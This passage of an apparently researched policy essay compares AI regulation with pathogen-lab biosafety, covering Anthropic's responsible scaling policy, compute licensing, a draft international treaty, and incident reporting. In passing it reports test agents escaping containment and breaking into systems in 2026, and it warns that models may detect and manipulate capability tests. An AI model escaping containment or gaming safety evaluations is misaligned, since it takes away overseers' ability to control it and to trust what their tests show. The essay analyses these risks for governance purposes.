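The best-known proposal is a voluntary policy that Anthropic (2023) published in September 2023, with "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. Level 1 covers harmless systems such as a chess program. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities, for example by giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to use. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can complete half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to define the warning signs for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model.

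Each level required two sets of precautions. Deployment measures governed how people used the model. Containment measures applied as soon as the company had the model, because someone might steal it or it might escape during internal use. At level 3, containment included enough security to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic also promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the containment measures in place, so the policy governed research as well as products.

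Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

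Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, including on some models that only staff use. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

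A company that sets its own thresholds will be tempted to change them when its models come close. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully replacing an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it had already promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Still, a university laboratory that takes NIH money cannot change the boundary between BSL-2 and BSL-3 when its work approaches it.

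Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund, who worry that some will now weaken theirs. Safety levels are a sensible way to match precautions to danger. But as long as each company sets its own levels, it will probably keep them only while doing so requires little sacrifice.

### Computing, funding, people and accidents

A licence for large training runs would require developers to get permission before starting any run above a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU and California already use thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively, to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither requires permission to train.

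The most sweeping American proposal of 2026 is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass the present Congress.

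*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could disempower humanity, or that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second half of the definition is too loose. Existing models match people at many tasks, so a court might find that companies are already selling superintelligence. The bill's ban on "precursor characteristics" has the same problem, because one of them is the ability to deceive people, which current models have.

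Ethics review can be made a condition of funding. Stanford University requires applicants to one of its AI grant programmes to explain how their project might harm society and what they will do about it, and it releases the money only after a panel has finished its review. In 2021 Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, reported on its first 41 proposals. In a survey, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers were judging a process they had to complete to get their money, and the influence on a design could have been small. The larger problem is that frontier developers pay for their own research, so a condition on grants would not apply to them.

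Wilson's proposed treaty would have made scientists in AI, as in biology, answer to professional bodies with codes of conduct. Licensing everyone who trains a model would be absurd, since millions of people can train a small one on ordinary equipment. A security check like the one Canada requires for access to the most dangerous pathogens would be much more reasonable for the few people who handle a frontier model's weights or test it with its safeguards off. Anthropic goes further, recommending that once models can dramatically speed up AI research, AI companies have controls that would stop even their chief executives from getting round the rules on using them.

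Compulsory incident reporting is probably the cheapest proposal, and California already requires it for the most serious incidents. A wider rule would cover every case in which a model gains access to a system it was not meant to reach, even if no one is harmed. Companies would also have to keep and search records of what their models did, because they cannot report a break-in they have not noticed. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep such records of all critical AI development once its models reach the threshold for automating research. Starting sooner would make sense, since the 2026 break-ins came from ordinary testing.

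### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds detailed plans for tracking chips and would restrict research. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

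| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with under 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer reports its code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and safety tests |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

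The upper limit is low by the standards of recent models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but they would need an exception to train a new one on that scale.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored group would be of limited use to anyone trying to break the rules.

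That holds only if training does not become more efficient, which is why the draft restricts research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in nine days. One invention, the transformer design behind most of today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

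The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. A technical body would classify this work as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where people who used to do restricted work are employed, and place auditors in some organisations.

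A serious weakness of the inspection rules is that the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A government could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, but that decision needs the agreement of both countries. The draft relies on their spies to make up for this weakness.

The draft may also be out of date in letting people keep running existing models. It allows this because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its model could replace a junior researcher. A treaty signed now might therefore have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more intrusive.

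Whether the treaty is justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that someone builds AI better than people at every task. Someone who accepts a 10 percent chance will find most milder proposals inadequate, while someone who puts it at one in 100,000 can reasonably think the treaty would do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty, and suggest starting with measures that build trust between countries.

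### One model under two rules

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, test how well it can hack, and let staff use it for several months before release. One possible law would require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations. Another would require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability.

The licence has the great advantage of applying before the model exists. The company can calculate in advance whether it needs one, and a regulator can check that calculation against the chips the company has. The regulator could also make a secure test environment a condition of the licence. But the number of computing operations is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by a model's abilities, but they use computing because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

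A capability test measures the danger more directly, but a company can run it only after doing at least some of the training. The test can itself cause harm, as it did at Hugging Face, and it can miss some of a model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. The tests were also supposed to leave a safety margin for further training, but in one area the company had to rely on rough predictions. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

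| What happens | Licence above 10²⁵ operations | Safeguards after a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The company plans the training run | Applies | Do not apply yet |
| An agent breaks out during the first hacking test | Helps if the licence sets rules for testing | Come too late |
| Staff add a dangerous ability with a little more training | Does not apply, unless further training counts | Apply if the company tests again |
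| Staff use the model for months before release | Helps if the licence covers internal use | Apply if the rule covers internal models |
| Two years later, a rival builds an equally able model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | Does not apply | Apply if the rival tests its model |

The last row uses the same threefold yearly fall in the operations needed. A regulator could keep up by cutting the threshold by two-thirds every year, but more and more small developers would then need a licence, and eventually so would people with ordinary computers. A capability rule needs no such adjustment, but it depends on every developer testing honestly, including small ones with little money for testing.

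Computing thresholds and capability tests work better together. A threshold can determine which developers must notify a regulator and secure their test environment before they start, and the tests can determine which further safeguards a model needs. This combination would still miss a small developer who trains a dangerous model with little computing power and never tests it. Oversight of biology has a similar gap for cheap projects in ordinary laboratories.

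### How far does the comparison with pathogen laboratories go?

A pathogen laboratory has to contain organisms, while an AI company has to contain both the model's weights, which someone could steal, and the running model's actions, which can do damage over the internet even if the weights stay where they are. As far as anyone has disclosed, only actions escaped containment in the accidents of 2026. Cutting off the internet is much cheaper than building a BSL-4 laboratory, though someone has to check that the connection is closed. Protecting the weights is harder. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks security at the strictest level, RAND's Security Level 5, is not currently possible. If he is right, companies cannot yet build the equivalent of a BSL-4 laboratory to protect weights from theft.

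Large AI facilities are easier to count than laboratories. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses so much power that it is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Facilities with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Governments could also track new chips from the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for these chips. Nobody has a comparable way to find the world's BSL-3 laboratories. But knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for, and the researchers using them may be in another country.

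An AI escape can be easier to stop than a disease outbreak or impossible to reverse, depending on what gets out. A developer who notices that an agent has escaped can switch it off if it is still running on the developer's computers, whereas containing SARS in Beijing took a mass quarantine. If a model's weights are stolen, the thief can copy them exactly with almost no effort, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

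Unlike a virus, though, a copied model cannot multiply without computers to run on. A large model needs expensive chips, so governments could use chip controls to limit the use of a stolen one. The nearest equivalent in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which does not stop anyone from using a stolen sample. Chip controls will become less effective as developers learn to run capable models on fewer chips.

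Anthropic recognised in 2023 that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher AI safety levels are for systems that nobody has built. The company compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". The difference is smaller for gain-of-function research, which also produces things that never existed before. But a virologist who starts with H5N1 knows that the original virus kills people, while an AI developer has fewer clues about what a larger model will do. This uncertainty is a reason to begin with strict containment, as the EU's contained-use directive does in cases of doubt, and relax it as evidence comes in.

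The comparison is weakest for bans on dangerous experiments. To find out whether a model can hack or help someone make a weapon, a company has to get it to try, often with its safeguards off. Virologists can do much vaccine research without making a virus more transmissible, although some of them think that doing so reveals which mutations to watch for. A ban on dangerous AI tests would therefore prevent companies from learning what their models can do. A ban on training very capable models makes more sense, because it would prevent the danger from arising. Some researchers object that such models could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues reply that the first models able to help might be untrustworthy.

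### Open research, competition and surveillance

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that restrictions on AI do hidden harm, for example by keeping people from developing new products and learning from trial and error. He thinks regulation held back nuclear power and nanotechnology in this way. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence.

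Thierer's objection is strong against a ban on teaching and publishing training methods, which could affect a good deal of ordinary computer science, but much weaker against a rule that only keeps test agents off the internet. A ban on teaching and publishing might also violate the US Constitution. American law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. In 1979 the government dropped its best-known case under this law, against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

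The objection about competition persuaded Anthropic. Thierer considers pauses futile because many countries would not agree to give up abilities that their adversaries were developing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Casar answers that no other industry sets its own limits on risk, which is a good argument for regulation but does not solve the problem of foreign rivals.

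Competition matters more for some rules than for others. A company that pauses for a year may lose its lead, but one that secures its test servers properly might lose a few weeks. Competition is therefore a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but a weak one against proper containment. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be easier to reach than a ban because neither country would have to give up the technology.

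Surveillance is a particular problem for bans on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that top conferences attract about 70,000 people, and that tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could feasibly interview 5,000 people. Governments did something comparable in the 1990s, when they funded peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills. But officials would have to watch far more people to find the work most likely to escape notice, which is a new approach developed by a few people with ordinary computers.

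Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race could be worse for freedom, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Inspections of data centres and test environments need much less surveillance of individuals, which is a good reason to try them first.

### Do governments already have a duty to act?

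Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the claim that experts generally agree the risk is not zero. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law that binds governments when delay could have irreversible results. They argue that this principle and the human right to life together require governments to regulate AI.

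The second step is the weakest, because lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires and whether it binds governments at all. The duty of prevention in customary law is better established, but the International Law Commission's articles on it cover only harm through "physical consequences", which may not include the harm done by a model that breaks into foreign computers. The right to life has no such limit, but human rights treaties mainly protect people in a state's territory or under its control.

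Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty would not specify which rules a government must adopt. A government could plausibly claim to have fulfilled it by requiring secure test environments, independent checks and accident reports, without banning any research. That claim would be much harder to defend if the government's rules exempted all work done before a model's release.
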